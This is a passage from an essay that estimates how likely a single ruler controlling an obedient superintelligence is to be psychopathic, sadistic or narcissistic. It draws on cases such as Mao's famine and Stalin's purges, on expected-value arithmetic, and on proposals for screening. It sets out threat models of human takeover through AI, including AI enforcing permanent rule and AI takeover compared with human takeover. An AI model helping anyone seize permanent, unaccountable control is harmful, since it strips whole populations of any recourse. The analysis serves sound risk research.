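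| Region | Expected harvest per person | State takes | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 400 kg | 150 kg | 300 kg | 150 kg |
| Less productive | 300 kg | 50 kg | 225 kg | 175 kg |

If people need 170 kilograms to survive, the richer region starves while the poorer one does not. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a ruler who believed the reports might not foresee it.

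Mao became more personally responsible once he had better information. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that in late 1958 he condemned the overworking and underfeeding of peasants and acknowledged that people had died. He also recognised that officials were neglecting peasants' welfare largely because they feared being called Rightists. Yet when he revived the Leap after his clash with Peng Dehuai at Lushan in July 1959, he launched a new and extremely harsh campaign against Rightists, which increased the pressure he had identified as a cause of the deaths.

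The following season, the harvest fell by about 15 percent, and the state took almost 40 percent of it. China exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed roughly 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Militiamen arrested and beat starving peasants who tried to flee, according to James C. Scott's review of *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books. By Scott's account, Mao did not act until October 1960.

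Mao may have deceived himself in the meantime. Early in 1959 he circulated a report by Zhao Ziyang, then an official in Guangdong, that villages there were hiding large amounts of grain, which gave him a convenient explanation for the shortages. Dikötter cites a gruesome report on abuses that probably reached Mao, but it dates from 30 November 1960, after the policy had changed, so it isn't evidence of what he knew when the decisions mattered most.

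| Part of the disaster | Did it need a callous ruler? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Communes and the steel drive | No | Ideology, haste and inexperience |
| False harvest reports | No | Officials' fear and ambition |
| Excessive grain quotas in 1958 | No | Inflexible rules and belief in false figures |
| Beatings and killings by local officials | Not to begin, but probably to go on for so long | Pressure to meet targets; no fear of punishment |
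| The new campaign after Lushan | Not necessarily | Wounded vanity; fear of losing authority |
| High quotas and exports until late 1960 | Probably, unless he deceived himself | Belief in hidden grain; subordinates too afraid to tell him |

The turn after Lushan is therefore the strongest evidence that Mao's personality caused deaths, and it suggests narcissism at least as much as callousness. Sadism explains almost nothing about it. John Gray, reviewing Dikötter's book in the New Statesman (2010), argues that changing direction as late as summer 1959 could have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions.

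Even if Gray is right, assigning Mao's personality a fixed percentage of the deaths would be a mistake. Suppose that 30 million people died, that 5 million would have died if Mao had changed course in 1959, and that nobody would have died without the communes and grain quotas. Mao's persistence then accounts for 25 million deaths, or 83 percent, and the system accounts for all 30 million. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 25 million of the deaths required both.

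### Ideologues without obvious dark traits

Dark traits are not necessary for leading mass killings if committed people with ordinary personalities have led them. Lenin is perhaps the best candidate for such a person among twentieth-century dictators. He lived modestly, disliked flattery and showed no sign of enjoying violence. But in August 1918 he ordered communists in Penza to hang at least a hundred rich peasants in public. When famine struck in 1921, he let in an American relief organisation, which fed about 10 million people a day at its peak. In March 1922, however, he told his colleagues that the famine was the ideal moment to seize the church's valuables, and that the more clergy they shot the better. He was plainly callous towards his enemies, though perhaps only because he saw them as enemies of the revolution.

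Pol Pot, whose regime caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, is a weaker candidate. Former pupils remembered him as a gentle teacher, and he kept his identity secret long after taking power, which is unusual for a narcissist. But his gentle manner is poor evidence of a gentle character, because he also had close comrades tortured and killed. In 1997, when his movement was collapsing, he ordered the murder of his old colleague Son Sen and members of Son Sen's family.

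Ideology and personality are also hard to separate because people with dark traits seem to be drawn to extremism. Althaus and Baumann cite studies in which dark-triad traits predicted greater willingness to engage in political violence, and in which sadistic and psychopathic traits predicted support for violence for ideological goals. They think the traits mostly lead to the beliefs, because personality changes less easily than opinion. That is plausible, but a violent movement could also make its members more callous. The studies also measured attitudes in living people, few of whom will ever have a dictator's power.

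If Althaus and Baumann are right that some rulers adopted a violent ideology partly because of their traits, comparing only rulers with the same ideology would underestimate the effect of personality. Ignoring ideology would overestimate it, because a violent ideology would have caused some of the same deaths under a milder believer.

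## What do the base rates imply for one ruler holding superintelligence?

Suppose one person controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and it reliably obeys him. It designs his weapons, runs his factories, looks for plots against him and does the work of his police and army. Nobody else has anything comparable, so nobody can remove him.

The scenario assumes that engineers have learned to make very capable AI obedient. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that this would create a new problem, because an AI that faithfully pursued its controllers' goals would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and plausibly nobody is trustworthy enough to hold it.

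Such a ruler could stay in power far longer than any past dictator. Human supporters change their minds, but according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal, and a world government without competitors might survive for an extremely long time. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI, and possibly immortal through mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for running a person's mind on a computer. Even without uploading, AI could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death.

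### Which group would the ruler come from?

The chance that this ruler has a dark trait depends on how he came to power. The ranges below are for psychopathy, the trait with the best population figures. Between 1.2 and 4.5 percent of the public count as psychopaths, depending on the test.

| How the ruler got control | Basis for the estimate | Share high in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from the public | Strict checklist; all instruments | 1–5% |
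| Elected leader | From the strict public rate to an average one standard deviation above the public's | 1–24% |
| Head of a company | Confidence interval for workers in certain organisations | 3–25% |
| Leader of a ruling party | Odds 2 to 17 times the public's, as for those workers | 2–44% |
| Seized power | Odds 10 to 50 times the public's | 11–70% |

Only the first and third ranges come from direct measurement, and the third covers several occupations, not just company heads. The range for elected leaders allows for the higher scores of German state candidates, though some of that gap may come from the questionnaires. About 12 percent of politicians would exceed the looser cut-off if they average half a standard deviation above the public, and 24 percent would if they average a full standard deviation above. Nobody has surveyed party leaders, and the multipliers for people who seize power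 are guesses.

Althaus and Baumann note that rulers chosen by lottery would be exactly as likely to be malevolent as the population at large. They say the same of rulers who inherit power, but heirs are not quite a random sample of the population. If the founder of a dynasty scored two standard deviations above the mean, his wife scored at the mean, and genes accounted for 40 percent of the variation, their children would on average score 0.4 standard deviations above the mean (2 × ½ × 0.4). Roughly 10 percent of such children would exceed the looser cut-off.

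The ruler could also start as an elected leader and later seize power. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, expects governments to take charge of the most advanced AI and thinks the sitting American president will probably control it. That would suggest using the range for elected leaders, but a president who used AI to make himself impossible to remove would have seized power. Not every president would do that, and Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to take over are more likely to have dark-triad traits.

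This last step can matter as much as everything before it. Suppose that 10 percent of leaders are psychopaths, and that half of the psychopaths and a tenth of the others would take permanent control if they could. Then 36 percent of those who took control would be psychopaths. Herd thinks that decent people might also take over if their AI advised them that the alternative was catastrophe. If 40 percent of the non-psychopaths would do so, the share of psychopaths falls to 12 percent.

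*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) argues that autocrats have to be extremely competent, and that selection for competence leaves less room for selection for evil. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want if he knew far more and had thought for far longer. Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. The argument is a reasonable warning against assuming that the most powerful man is also the worst, but someone can be in the top 1 percent for both competence and callousness.

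### How likely is a sadist?

Sadism matters more than psychopathy in this scenario, but it has no usable population rate. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, guesses that 5 to 50 percent of people would keep hurting others for non-strategic reasons even if they felt perfectly secure. Commenting on that essay, Herd guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy once nothing threatens them. He put the risk for a ruler at about 10 percent, because psychopaths seek and gain power.

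Going from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by 11. The same multiplier would turn a population rate of 0.1 percent into a 1 percent chance of a sadistic ruler, and a rate of 5 percent into a 37 percent chance. Since nobody knows which population rate is right, the evidence is consistent with any chance in that range.

The multiplier for sadism may also be smaller than the one for callousness. Another commenter on the same essay compared politics to baseball, in which players have to run but those who love running have no particular advantage. Winning power may require hurting people, but someone who enjoys hurting them will waste effort on it, get a bad reputation and find it harder to keep allies. The same commenter accepts, however, that sadists may seek powerful positions because those positions give them victims.

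### What superintelligence would change

Much of the cruelty in twentieth-century dictatorships was useful to the ruler. Stalin wanted confessions from prisoners and labour from the camps, and Mao's government took grain from peasants to feed the cities and export. A ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's confession, labour or grain. If AI could detect every conspiracy in advance, he would not need public terror to prevent conspiracies either.

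A ruler with superintelligence would also no longer depend on frightened or ambitious officials for information. Herd describes a regional party chief in Ryazan who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. The region then slaughtered so many animals that it crippled its future output. An AI that counted the cattle would have exposed the scheme early. It could likewise have exposed China's false harvest reports of 1958, which helped to starve millions of people without anyone intending it.

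But superintelligence would also remove the limits dictators have faced. Stalin's death allowed his successors to free more than a million prisoners within weeks. Fear of revolt has made some rulers cautious, and subordinates have sometimes refused to carry out the worst orders. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power supply in March 1945, many officials and officers quietly failed to comply, whereas an AI that reliably obeyed would have carried out the order.

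Ordinary people would lose their bargaining power too. Even a brutal dictator usually needs most of his subjects alive and working, because they pay taxes and serve in the army. Once machines did all the work, how well people lived, and whether they lived at all, would depend almost entirely on what the ruler wanted.

### Narcissism, callousness and sadism under total control

A narcissistic ruler would still want admiration, but he could get it without hurting anyone. Habryka thinks Putin probably loves adoration and probably enjoys it slightly less when his admirers are suffering. A superintelligence could give such a ruler a world of prosperous, sincerely grateful subjects.

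The danger is in how he would treat critics. When Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao damaged his own programme to protect his pride. With a superintelligence, a ruler like Mao could abolish criticism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists technology for shaping human preferences among the ways a regime could make its values permanent. Herd accepts that a ruler could use AI to make everyone think highly of him, but doubts that this would have to be very harmful. This seems to understate the harm, because people who are unable to think badly of the ruler could not tell him when he is making a mistake.

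A callous ruler would lose most of his reasons for cruelty, since he never valued it for itself. Forethought notes that people with dark-triad traits often behave badly for instrumental reasons, and that a world leader with amazing technology would have fewer such reasons. He would have no reason to help anyone either, but Herd answers that making everyone rich would cost him almost nothing, in which case even a trace of concern for others would be enough.

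That argument works only if the ruler cares at least a little about other people, and it assumes that they are not in his way. A ruler with no concern for them would remove them if he wanted their land for some grand project. One commenter on Habryka's essay suggests that a selfish ruler might instead leave the universe unused and keep only a small court, whose members live and die at his whim.

A sadistic ruler would still want to be cruel and would no longer have any reason to hold back. *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the other person is really suffering, so replacing real victims with AI simulations might not satisfy him if he knew they were simulated.

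Habryka's best argument is that very few people would want to keep creating new victims. A vengeful ruler might torture everyone he hated for as long as he liked, which would be horrible, but he would need to keep creating more victims to outweigh the good done by a civilisation spread across many planets. *What is malevolence?* lists a related question as unanswered: how far sadists would want suffering that they could never observe. This matters because a sadist who wanted to watch the suffering could watch only a limited amount of it.

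But this reassurance depends on the ruler wanting a large and happy civilisation as well as his revenge. If he wants only his small court, nothing would outweigh the suffering inside it.

Fanaticism, like sadism, could lead a ruler to want people to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts it as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include everyone outside their ideology. Such a ruler could keep people imprisoned forever without enjoying it, so a low chance of sadism does not by itself mean a low chance of disaster.

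### The case for pessimism

Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits have repeatedly won supreme power, and that advanced AI might let one of them, or a small group, take control of the whole world. They reason that such a ruler could then make his rule permanent, which would destroy any prospect of a better future, and that nobody would be left to restrain him if he was sadistic. Their argument requires only that this outcome be likely enough to be worth preventing, given how bad it would be.

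Althaus and Baumann also expect people with these traits to make AI more dangerous before anyone controls the world. Someone who enjoys risk may ignore signs that an AI system is not under control, and someone who readily makes threats is more likely to turn a dispute between AI powers into a war. They call the evidence for some of these links fairly weak. Their historical examples are also less certain than they suggest, since it is unclear whether Hitler or Mao was a sadist, but their argument would still hold if both men were only callous and vengeful.

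The pseudonymous writer cousin_it reaches a pessimistic conclusion without assuming that the ruler is unusual. cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable. The same ruler, King Leopold II of Belgium, treated Belgians well but treated the Congolese, over whom he had more power, atrociously. cousin_it and Herd still disagreed after exchanging and revising their statements for about a month in 2026, through some ten rounds.

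Leopold at least needed Congolese labour. cousin_it thinks a better comparison may be the early United States, which did not need the Native Americans for anything and took their land. A ruler with enough territory to spare might still keep people as favourites, but he could just as easily create new favourites and discard the old ones. A ruler who wanted to do good could impose his religion or ideology on everyone.

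Nor does cousin_it expect a wise AI adviser to stop the ruler, since rulers have always preferred yes-men and would choose AI that agreed with them. Constant agreement would inflate the ruler's view of himself and make other people seem less real to him. This fits what happened to Hitler among his admirers and to Mao after two decades of success.

### Herd's case that secure power improves people

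Herd argues that history, though it looks bad, is poor evidence about a ruler with superintelligence, because no ruler has ever been truly secure. Most monarchs and dictators risked death if they lost power, and often their families did too. They competed with rivals, relied on liars and wanted wealth that they could get only by taking it from others. Herd thinks these pressures explain most of the harm and that a superintelligence would remove them all.

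His second premise is that most people, including most psychopaths, wish others more good than harm. This is largely why he can be optimistic even if a high share of rulers are psychopaths. He thinks a callous man with a little goodwill and unlimited wealth would still treat people well.

Herd's third premise is that character changes more than people suppose. He argues that a ruler with centuries to live and nothing to fear would gradually lose the habits of anger and defensiveness. Such a ruler would hear criticism, ask his AI whether the critics were right and get an honest answer. Most people would also rather be remembered as heroes than villains if both were equally easy. Herd therefore says that secure power "purifies", disagreeing with those who say that power corrupts, and he expects most rulers to end up wanting roughly what their subjects want.

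Herd makes an exception for people with extreme sadism or an extreme lack of empathy, who he thinks would not improve even if they were completely safe. He estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that a ruler from among the people most likely to gain control would be this horrible, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

Herd still doesn't recommend giving one person a superintelligence. He and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build one, or to build one that follows human values in general. They disagree about whether a few people or many should control it if those are the only options. Herd fears that if many people had AI able to invent new weapons, the most vicious would strike first. cousin_it replies that everyone else's defences would improve at the same time, and that the danger from an unaccountable ruler is much more certain.

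### Herd's premises against the historical evidence

Good evidence supports Herd's claim that ignorance and practical incentives caused much of the harm under dictators, including much of the Great Leap famine.

The claim that security makes rulers kinder is harder to support, because several dictators did not become milder as threats to them receded. Stalin had beaten his last serious rivals by 1929, years before the Great Terror began. After 1945 he had won the war and nobody in the leadership could challenge him, yet he was preparing a case against his own doctors when he died. Kim Il-sung's cult grew enormously after he removed most of his rivals.

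Stalin still had enemies abroad and was growing old, as Herd could point out, but his fear seems to have depended at least as much on his suspicious nature as on real danger. Such a man might not feel safe with a superintelligence either. He might suspect its engineers, or suspect that the AI was only pretending to obey. Herd's argument depends on whether the ruler feels secure, and no technology can guarantee that unless it also changes how he thinks.

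Greed also seems less dependent on need than Herd assumes. He points out that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not have to extract from anyone. But Leopold was already a king before he had any rubber, and he spent much of the money on palaces and monuments. If a ruler's ambitions grow with his means, he might be unwilling to share even with a galaxy's resources at his disposal.

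The premise about honest advice has the most evidence against it. Mao rejected Peng Dehuai's accurate criticism, and Stalin rejected repeated warnings of the German invasion. Herd thinks self-deception would be harder with a superintelligence, because the ruler would have to order it to soften its answers and would remember doing so. That difference is real, but Herd also expects people to give such orders when questions become painful, and a narcissist might see nothing wrong with giving them.

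The experiments on power suggest that it may amplify the character people already have, so most people might behave better with power while the rest behave worse. Althaus and Baumann also report that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and have no established treatment, though there is no evidence on whether these traits would remain stable over centuries.

Whether a ruler improves could depend on the order in which he gains knowledge and abilities. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler with godlike powers. He might realise that the Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them if he first gained a perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, but if he could edit his own mind first, he might fix his Nazi beliefs in place to protect them from doubt. Herd thinks few people would lock in their values, because they would give up their freedom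 to change. Commenters reply that religious people might do it to avoid losing their faith. *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* mentions that a lone dictator might never reflect on his values at all.

Hereditary rulers come closest to a direct test, because many of them did not have to fight for power. Herd looked at some who had lived fairly free of pressure and thought that about half had ruled well. The other half, he says, fell under the influence of nobles and ignored the commoners. He doesn't list these rulers or explain how he chose them, and another commenter points out that subjects have always liked to say that a good king had bad advisers. Even if Herd is right, only about half of these secure rulers ruled well, though he expects a superintelligent adviser to raise that figure.

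Herd also considers Russian serf owners, who in his account exploited their serfs for money but were rarely sadistic. He says he knows the period only from asking AI models about it. One exception was Darya Saltykova, a noblewoman whom the Russian authorities convicted in 1768 of killing 38 of her serfs, most of them women and girls. She had nothing obvious to gain from the killings. One case can't establish how common sadism was, but hers shows that a wealthy person could still be extremely cruel to people at her mercy.

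Herd's estimate of 1 to 10 percent is therefore a personal judgement that history can neither confirm nor rule out. If security does not improve people as he expects, the chance of a ruler who is neglectful, vengeful or unwilling to accept correction is much higher than the chance of a sadist.

### How large a risk is too large?

Even a small chance of a sadist can outweigh a large chance of a decent ruler. Let an ordinary ruler's reign be worth 1 and a sadist's be worth −10, with 0 standing for an empty future. If the chance of a sadist is *p*, then:

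expected value = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*

The expected value turns negative once *p* exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At the lower end of Herd's range, 1 percent, it is 0.89, which is nearly as good as being certain of an ordinary ruler. At the upper end, 10 percent, it is −0.1, so an empty future would be slightly better. Accepting Herd's whole argument therefore doesn't settle whether the gamble is worth taking.

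The worse a sadist's rule would be, the smaller the chance of one needed to make the expected value of a single ruler negative. If his rule were 100 times as bad as an ordinary ruler's is good, any chance above 1 in 101 would be enough. If Habryka is right that revenge stays small compared with the size of a civilisation, a sadist's rule might even be good on balance, and the expected value would then be positive however likely a sadist was.

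Callous rulers lower the threshold even if they hurt no one, because they reduce the share who could do good. If 40 percent of possible rulers would leave the future empty, worth 0, then at most 60 percent would do good, and the expected value would turn negative once the chance of a sadist passed 5.5 percent.

An empty future may also be the wrong comparison. If people could instead share control of AI and expect a future worth 0.8, a single ruler would be the worse choice if the chance that the ruler was a sadist exceeded 1.8 percent. If the alternative were an AI that obeyed nobody, the answer would depend on that AI's values. Habryka would much rather have Putin in charge than risk a future shaped by inhuman values or by nothing at all. Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because sadism and revenge seem less likely in AI.

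### One permanent ruler or ten in succession

Countries have usually survived bad rulers by outliving them. If each ruler has a 10 percent chance of being a sadist, independently of the others, the chance that ten successive rulers include at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

If each ruler has a 10 percent chance of being a sadist, the expected share of time under a sadist is 10 percent whether there is one permanent ruler or ten successive rulers with equally long reigns. One permanent ruler can look safer because ten rulers are more likely to include a sadist, but a sadist among the ten is eventually replaced, and his successors can release the prisoners. With one permanent ruler, there is a 90 percent chance that no sadist ever rules and a 10 percent chance that one rules for ever.

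Succession protects people only if no ruler can abolish it. If all ten rulers controlled a superintelligence in turn, any of them might use it to stay in power. If every sadist did so and nobody else did, the 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten is a sadist would become the chance of permanent rule by a sadist. Limits on what each ruler can do with the AI would then matter more than term limits.

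Sharing control might help more. If five people drawn independently from the same group had to decide by majority, the chance that at least three were sadists would be under 1 percent. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. But people who rise together tend to choose one another, so their characters are not independent. One member can also take over, as Stalin did after starting out in a collective leadership. The AI itself would therefore have to be bound by majority rule and refuse orders from any one member.

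### Screening candidates for power

Althaus and Baumann propose testing for dark traits in candidates for the most powerful positions. But most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can see which answers to avoid. *What is malevolence?* describes self-report surveys as almost useless for identifying the most dangerous people when much is at stake, since the people who cheat on them are probably the more worrying ones.

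Even an imperfect test would reduce the risk of choosing a sadist if candidates could not cheat. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are sadists, and that a test catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others. The test rejects more non-sadists (90) than sadists (80), but only 20 of the 830 candidates who pass are sadists, so the risk falls from 10 to 2.4 percent. If the sadists learn to fake the test and it catches only 30 percent of them, the risk falls only to 8 percent.

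Brain scans might be harder to fake. Researchers could look for signs of pleasure, or an absence of distress, when someone sees another person in pain. But they would have to develop the method on people with known traits, mostly diagnosed psychopaths, and Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are unlike those psychopaths. A government could also misuse any trusted test by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

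Former associates are a better source than the candidate, because they have seen how he behaves when he has no need to impress anyone. Background checks for top-secret security clearances already include interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. For someone who might control a superintelligence, the most useful witnesses would be people who once worked under him and no longer depend on him. They should be interviewed separately and in confidence, and describe specific events, such as what he did to a subordinate who had made a mistake.

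Associates can still be wrong, as Zinoviev and Kamenev were about Stalin. A charming candidate may have fooled his friends, and his rivals have reason to lie to make him look worse. A rich or powerful candidate can also bribe or frighten his associates, so the interviews would have to take place before he had much power over them.

Someone also has to act on the test results. Althaus and Baumann argue that trusted and accurate tests would have made it common knowledge that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, greatly reducing their chances of winning power. But the Soviet party leaders had Lenin's warning about Stalin and kept him anyway, because his allies feared Trotsky more. A company or government that believes it is racing a dangerous competitor might make the same choice.

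Screening also works only on people who apply for a position. Someone who seizes control of an AI system never takes the test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, power-seeking people already in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A ruler who passed at 45 might have changed by 60, when nobody could make him retake the test.
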